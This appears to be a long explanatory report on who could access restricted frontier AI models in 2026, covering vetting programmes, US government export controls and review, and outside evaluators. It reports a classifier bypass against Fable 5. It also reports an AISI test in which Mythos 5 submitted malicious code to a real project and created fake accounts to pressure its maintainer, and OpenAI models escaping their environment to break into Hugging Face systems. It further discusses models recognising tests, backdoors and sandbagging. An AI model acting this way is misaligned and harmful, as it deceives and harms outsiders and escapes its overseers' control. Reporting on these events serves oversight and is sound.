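Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) without an invitation. The program has three tiers, which all include Mythos but differ in what the safeguards allow.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they may do | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to break-ins, analyse malicious software, confirm flaws | No default limit | Two days |
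| Red Team Access | Organisations | Break into systems with the owner's permission, write exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Test those systems with permission, study the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, an applicant must also run background checks and supply evidence of its work, such as staff qualifications or a recognised testing accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

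Some uses remain forbidden at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that tests its customers' systems needs separate permission. Approved users may still run into mistaken blocks. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

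Biologists have a separate programme. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks still on, so that nobody would receive a dangerous ability their work did not need.

### How OpenAI and Google chose their users

OpenAI had started vetting security users two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that anyone could use with safeguards. People who wanted to do riskier security work had to show who they were and that they could be trusted, and those who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI banned both groups from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without authorisation.

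TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that by August OpenAI had divided its security project, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and offered approved users a special model. GPT-6 Cyber has tighter limits. OpenAI gave it first to a small number of approved customers because it could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity abilities as Critical, above the High level it had used when judging gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This could prevent accidents during a permitted test, but it would not help if the researcher set harmful limits.

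Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first withheld it from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It gave access first to trusted cyber defenders, then to paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). On 13 October, Google added the model to its Gemini app and to AI Mode in its search engine (Moon, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, 2026).

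| | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Google: Gemini 4 Argon at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Verified security workers, including individuals, and life scientists | Selected organisations in the Red tier of Daybreak | A small group of trusted cyber defenders |
| How the company checks them | Identity or business records, plus evidence of security work for higher tiers | Approval for the Red tier and again for this model, with strict login rules | Google chose the first testers |
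| What they may do | Depends on the tier | Investigate flaws, reproduce them in authorised test systems, check repairs | Work on cyber defence |
| How long the limits lasted | Still in force in November 2026 | Still in force in November 2026 | About two weeks before wider release |

The login and approval rules for GPT-6 Cyber come from TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory.

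Google's restriction was one stage of a wider release, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI run lasting programs that limit access to vetted users. Two weeks would have given defenders little time for repairs, since Anthropic found that repairing a single serious flaw took that long on average. But repair may not have been the main purpose. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. A short trial with a few expert users can be useful for testing this.

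### Choosing the winners

A security company with Mythos can find flaws that a competitor without it would miss. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Anthropic chose such companies because a flaw in their software could harm many people. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

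That is a sensible way to choose the first 50 users, but it also favours companies that are already large. Anthropic itself benefited first, because its technical staff used Mythos Preview before any partner did. They estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though the company thought its research as a whole had sped up by much less.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run work of this kind. The criteria published in October make the process somewhat fairer, because applicants can now see what evidence they need and can reapply after seven days if they fail. Anthropic still writes the criteria and decides who meets them, although the US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier.

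### Small defenders and academics

Large companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers often have no security budget. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetting customers by identity protects companies that can afford expensive contracts and leaves independent maintainers to deal with what the models discover. The May figures support part of this complaint. Volunteers were receiving reports faster than they could write patches, and few of them could use the model that produced the reports.

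Anthropic responded in August by promising $35 million in free use to organisations that help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It also let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions. This is a narrower form of Shevlane's structured access, because users get the result of one fixed task rather than a general tool. A criminal could still learn something from a list of flaws, but the tool is meant only for code that the customer owns.

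Since October, an open-source maintainer with a paid Claude account has also been able to apply for Defense Access. In February, OpenAI committed $10 million in free use, mainly for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. These measures address the complaint about access better than the one about workload. A volunteer who already has too many reports needs time, and free use of a model helps only as far as the model can write patches the volunteer trusts.

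A university can apply to Anthropic's programme as an organisation, and an individual researcher can apply for the lowest tier. But writing exploits requires Red Team Access, and applicants for that tier must show that they are a testing firm, a government team or an organisation's own team of testers. A research group that wants to check Anthropic's claims about the model's most dangerous skills does not fit these categories well. The programme exists to secure software, so it adds little public scrutiny of the model.

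### Caution as marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. DeepLearning.AI's article compared the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and concluded that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". The article argued that Anthropic had little to lose by attracting attention before a commercial launch while its model was ahead of competitors'. Axios made the related point that Anthropic and OpenAI could keep dangerous skills away from criminals and charge approved customers for them while considering going public.

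The comparison with GPT-2 fits the publicity around Mythos Preview better than the danger it posed. OpenAI's warnings in 2019 were mostly predictions, whereas Anthropic could point to software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and patched. Within weeks, Mozilla had fixed hundreds more, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Neither organisation relied on Anthropic's description of its product, though Mozilla got its results by using the model.

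Anthropic had also said from the beginning that it wanted to offer models of this kind widely once it had suitable safeguards, and it released Fable 5 to the public after nine weeks. This is equally consistent with a real safety plan and a well-timed marketing campaign. Prices are slightly better evidence. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, but since June Anthropic has charged no premium for the restricted version, and Mythos and Fable have cost the same, most recently $8. OpenAI charges $20 for GPT-6 Cyber, well above what it charges for its general GPT-6 models.

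## June 2026: the US government decides who may use new models

In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. In June, the US government took over part of that decision for the newest models. Over four weeks, it announced a voluntary review, forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to limit one of its models to customers officials had approved.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
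|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on a voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic takes them offline for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, and the government lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
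| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 4 August | The White House shows companies its review framework but does not publish it |

### A voluntary review

The government was already testing models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

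Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a more formal process, including classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could volunteer such a model for government review and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

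Under the order's text, the review can last up to 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually described the 30 days as the period before public release.

The order also ruled out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence this way, because the order cited no statute authorising it and Congress had not passed one.

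### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat sharing technology with them there as a "deemed export".

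Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found the choice of rule odd, because the rule concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users but the letter covered every foreigner. The essay also questioned whether Anthropic had exported anything, since foreign customers had received only the models' answers, not the weights. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news service, reported that the letter also relied on a law allowing temporary controls on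 emerging technologies essential to national security.

Members of Congress wrote to the department on 18 June to ask whether it had followed the consultation and public notice process that this law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They also asked for the facts and technical evaluation behind the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

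### The government's security case

The administration said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards could use the hacking capabilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted users. Within days of the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards.

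Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official criticised how the company had responded to problems with the release. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a "cyber weapon". Sacks thought the announcement had alarmed people but said there was "some truth" to it. Anthropic had warned officials about these abilities, so it had little reason to be surprised when they took a reported bypass seriously.

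### What the Amazon report showed

The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said on 12 June that the demonstration it had seen had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known. On 30 June it added that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

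Anthropic had a stake in this result, but outsiders reached a similar view. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), carried by ABC News.

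Stamos's argument is a stronger response to the evidence in the report than to the government's wider fear. A bypass that unlocked all of Fable's hacking skills would have given the public abilities that other models could not match. Nobody had yet found such a bypass, and the Amazon technique was much narrower. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

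Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing, because every safeguard in the industry has some such weakness.

### OpenAI's approved customers

Before GPT-5.6 came out, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, that they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

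OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. Sol found flaws and some building blocks for attacks in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged it below the Critical level in its safety policy.

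OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access on 26 June but did not name them. Officials approved each one individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI described a milder process, in which it shared the partners' names with the government and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Neither account explains why officials would reject a customer.

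OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the best route to a wide release within weeks, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the limits kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Sam Altman, its chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

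Officials can test a model's safeguards without deciding which companies may buy it. Choosing customers makes sense if the safeguards may fail, because trustworthy users are then the main protection. It also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors, as Anthropic's own choice of partners had done.

### How the models returned

On the day of OpenAI's limited release, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters that more than 100 organisations were included, among them many large companies. The administration did not reveal how it had chosen them. Anthropic's partners abroad had to wait for access.

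Fable 5 returned on 1 July for users in every country, with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon technique. When Anthropic announced the return, it promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments and did not say whether the government had required any of them.

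GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after 13 days. CAISI had evaluated it, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said the approval process involved the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick, and described "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Mythos 5 was still limited to a small set of American organisations that day. By October, security workers could apply to Anthropic for access.

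### A review, a request and an order

The three steps gave the companies different amounts of freedom.

| | Voluntary review | Request to OpenAI | Directive to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 14409 | No binding legal power | Export control law |
| Penalty for refusing | None in the order | None stated | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Who chooses the users | Developer and government together choose early partners | OpenAI proposes names and officials respond | The Commerce Department decides on licences for foreign nationals |

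In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amount to licensing without a law. Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration on AI, also described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly that a president could secretly use such a system to favour allies. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge decisions in court.

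OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios, which is some evidence that it was not simply giving in to a threat. But the directive had shown what the government could do to a company that displeased it, and OpenAI would have known this when it agreed to the limits.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August and went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. It gave the public no text. Most of what outsiders know comes from people at the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

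- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- Officials from several agencies may examine a model for up to 30 days, preferably in a version close to release.
- During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access.
- Open models are outside the framework, which also says that nothing in it restricts them once they are public.

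The limit on employees could matter a great deal, because reviews of public releases do not normally cover a company's own use of a model before release, such as Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview. But it is unclear from the accounts whose employees the limit applies to or how strict it is.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some smaller developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Others thought the exclusion would help open developers catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles.

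It makes sense to keep some of the tests secret, because published questions could reveal attack methods and developers could train a model to pass them. Neither reason explains why the public cannot see what counts as a covered model or who qualifies as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but having independent research centres with security clearance check them, while the national standards institute publishes the criteria for partners. At present the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside government can catch a mistake.

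The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's analysis, examined it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The review process in late 2026 was therefore voluntary for developers, and others could see little of it. The Commerce Department also kept the export powers it had used in June. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would move oversight to a civilian-led federal body. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, said this work should happen "where it can be seen and questioned".

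### What outsiders could check

The June decisions were almost as hard to examine. The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg obtained a copy, and the letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company later described Amazon's findings in general terms, and experts such as Stamos could assess an analysis of them.

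By withdrawing Fable, the government also removed most of the means of checking its reasons for doing so. While the model was offline, independent researchers could not test the bypass on it or investigate whether the same method led to anything worse. Other models remained available, so a researcher with the details could still have repeated the comparison that mattered most to Anthropic's defence.

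### Users and researchers abroad

Under the directive, a British hospital and a foreign intelligence service would both need a licence. On its face, the directive also covered foreign staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the episode would push other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones. It contrasted the US approach with the EU's AI Act, which also lets European officials demand access to a model, but under powers set out in a public law.

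American allies do not know whether their governments can become trusted partners under the August framework. A country that cannot get a model early may have to defend its hospitals and banks against attacks that the model's first users already know how to prevent.

Competitors quickly took advantage of the shutdown. Z.AI released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and advertised that customers in any country could run it on their own machines. A Japanese developer promoted its model as free of export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, regard these releases as responses to US policy. The directive may have influenced their timing and advertising, but such models take much longer than a day to train. Chinese open models had also been gaining users since late 2024, so the directive cannot explain most of their popularity.

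Graylin and Rosenwasser add that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that the ban locked out most of the laboratories' engineers. This conclusion is too strong, because many people born abroad have since become US citizens. Even so, a company that had to exclude a large minority of its engineers would find it harder to fix the safeguards that worried the government.

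### What withdrawing one model achieved

In terms of marginal risk, the case for the directive depends on which danger it was meant to prevent. If the aim was to stop people using Amazon's technique to find ordinary software flaws, withdrawing Fable achieved very little, because an attacker could get the same results from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, whose weights were public. If the aim was to prevent a complete bypass, the withdrawal removed access to skills that few other models had, but the government had shown no evidence of such a bypass.

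Anthropic later proposed a way to rate bypasses that helps explain the disagreement. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two but might score higher on ease of discovery, since it was little more than a request to repair some code. An official who heard that a simple request got past the safeguards could reasonably be alarmed before learning how little it produced.

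A hostile user could have gained much more from Mythos 5 than from Fable, but only vetted partners had Mythos 5, and taking it from them slowed defensive work. The government could have suspended particular foreign partners while it investigated, instead of requiring a licence for every foreign national.

The case for limiting GPT-5.6 Sol was somewhat stronger. When it appeared on 26 June, Fable was offline and only selected organisations could use Mythos, so the public had no comparable hosted model. A short delay gave officials time to examine the safeguards before the public had access to one. Once Fable returned on 1 July, restricting Sol prevented less additional misuse. The restriction ended eight days later.

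The government could pause and restore these models only because their developers hosted them. The August framework excludes open models, and later that month Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, even though the model can carry out complete cyberattacks. Reviewing closed models can still give defenders time, since Epoch AI estimates that these models' lead over open ones in cybersecurity is many times longer than 30 days.

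## Outside evaluators in 2026: who may examine a model the public cannot use

Government agencies test AI models before release, and so do outside evaluators, organisations that examine a model under an agreement with its developer and report on it. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Another, Apollo Research, studies whether models secretly work against their developers. When a company restricts a model or never releases it, outside evaluators may be the only people who can independently check the company's claims. In autumn 2026, evaluators and developers argued over how much evaluators could see and how much they could tell the public.

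### What an evaluator needs

A sound finding depends on how deeply an evaluator can examine the model, what the developer explains about it, how much time the evaluator has and whether the evaluator may publish. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss the first three and argue that one cannot replace another. For example, testers who can only send requests to a model will have great difficulty finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), even if they have the full training data.

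Evaluators have often had little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run the tests they already have but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

A review from May 2026 shows why access to information and the right to publish also matter. Anthropic had reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026), which had seen unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence. Nobody could have found the counting mistake by testing the model, and an evaluator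 without the right to publish could have told only Anthropic.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can do with the model | Send requests and read the answers and reasoning, with refusals and filters switched off if needed | Fine-tune it and see how probable each word of an answer was | Read and change its internal activity, and examine its filters directly |
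| What the developer explains | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and its safeguards | How it ran its own tests | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| What testers can find | Obvious weaknesses and a rough measure of ability | Abilities hidden by refusals, rare behaviour and weak points in filters | Behaviour that requests alone would miss, such as deliberate underperformance |
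| When it might suit | A small update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the results |

Seeing probabilities makes rare behaviour much easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who can only send requests would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers with level 2 access can calculate the probability of that answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

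Deeper access also gives testers more information that they could steal or lose. They could use the probabilities to work out parts of the model's design, and criminals could use records of successful attacks on its filters. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think companies could already offer level 2 safely, with measures such as temporary accounts and tools that leave the weights on the developer's servers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had received level 3 access to a closed model.

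### New models and the UK institute

The AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time that month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

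The policy cannot have been a complete ban, since the institute had tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 around its launch in June. The request described by Politico was also for a delay rather than a permanent refusal. But a delay past the release date makes the test much less useful, because the developer can no longer use the result to decide whether to release the model. The institute could test the public versions like any other customer, but their safeguards would hide some of what the models can do, and request limits might leave it with too few results.

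Other evaluators, including METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and METR published a summary of its evaluation the day the model came out. Anthropic therefore had time for outside testing, but the British government had to rely on an American nonprofit for an independent view of a model its citizens could already use.

### A test that reached a real project

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

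The obvious precaution is to cut the model off from the internet and have it work in an imitation. This protects strangers but makes the test less realistic, and a model that detects the imitation may behave better than it otherwise would. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often described the situation as a test. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop reflected better behaviour. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

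Evaluators learn little about what a model can do without its safeguards if they leave them on, so they need to test without them and treat a powerful model as a hazard during the test. After similar concerns about other AI agents, METR (2026) did an initial check of its own evaluations and reported in August that it had no evidence of a model hacking outsiders during them.

### Promises of editorial independence

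In September 2026 the heads of both leading American developers promised outside evaluators much more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman offered them desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

A month later, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

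The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who examines several companies will learn how each one trains its models and may unintentionally pass some of that on. But the same facts often matter for safety. For example, the amount of computing power a company uses is a trade secret, but it is also evidence of how quickly its models are likely to improve. If the company alone decides which facts are too sensitive to publish, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion without changing the conclusion.

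Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to see some safety-relevant information in private, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would then give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is better than asking the public to trust Anthropic, as long as readers can tell how much the evaluators had to leave out.

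Money can also compromise independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. It hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. Accenture is already a major user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic acknowledged that the money for evaluation should come from a shared fund or from governments, but said neither existed yet. Donations can pay for some of this work, as METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

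### METR's redacted assessment

METR's work at Anthropic was the first large test of these promises. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which nobody can find out by using the company's products. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

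METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Both figures were uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether it mattered. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

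Readers can still judge part of the argument, because METR published its analysis of test scores. That analysis put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is too wide to support METR's narrower conclusion, so a reader who accepts the conclusion is trusting METR's judgment of documents that almost nobody else can see. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which is a good reason to want a second opinion.

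The assessment revealed that Anthropic was less definite in private than in public about the speed-up from AI. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than double, but a private version that METR also read called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

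A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who runs its British and Irish business, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December.

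Anthropic has a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since methods that speed up AI research could help every developer move faster, including careless ones. This is a strong reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to refuse Byrne's request, because letting a few MPs read the report in private is unlikely to help other developers unless it leaks. Each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by showing the committee the report in a secure room and not letting anyone keep a copy.

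### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. On 22 September it said that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as just before launch, but it named no partner and set no conditions. It chose four groups on 16 November, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
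- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest round of reinforcement learning and can set its own priorities within that round.
- **Transluce**, a research organisation, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Access during training matters because a model can do damage long before anyone plans to release it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment the company was running them in and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this. Such a test also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model, or how staff respond to an alarm.

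The pilot gives evaluators some of what they need. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues routinely ignored safety alerts, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

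Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an independent check, since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's staff.

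Within three weeks, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo said it might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so a future report that finds nothing wrong will at least come with a warning about what Apollo could not examine.

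| Review | What the evaluator could see | What the company could remove | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
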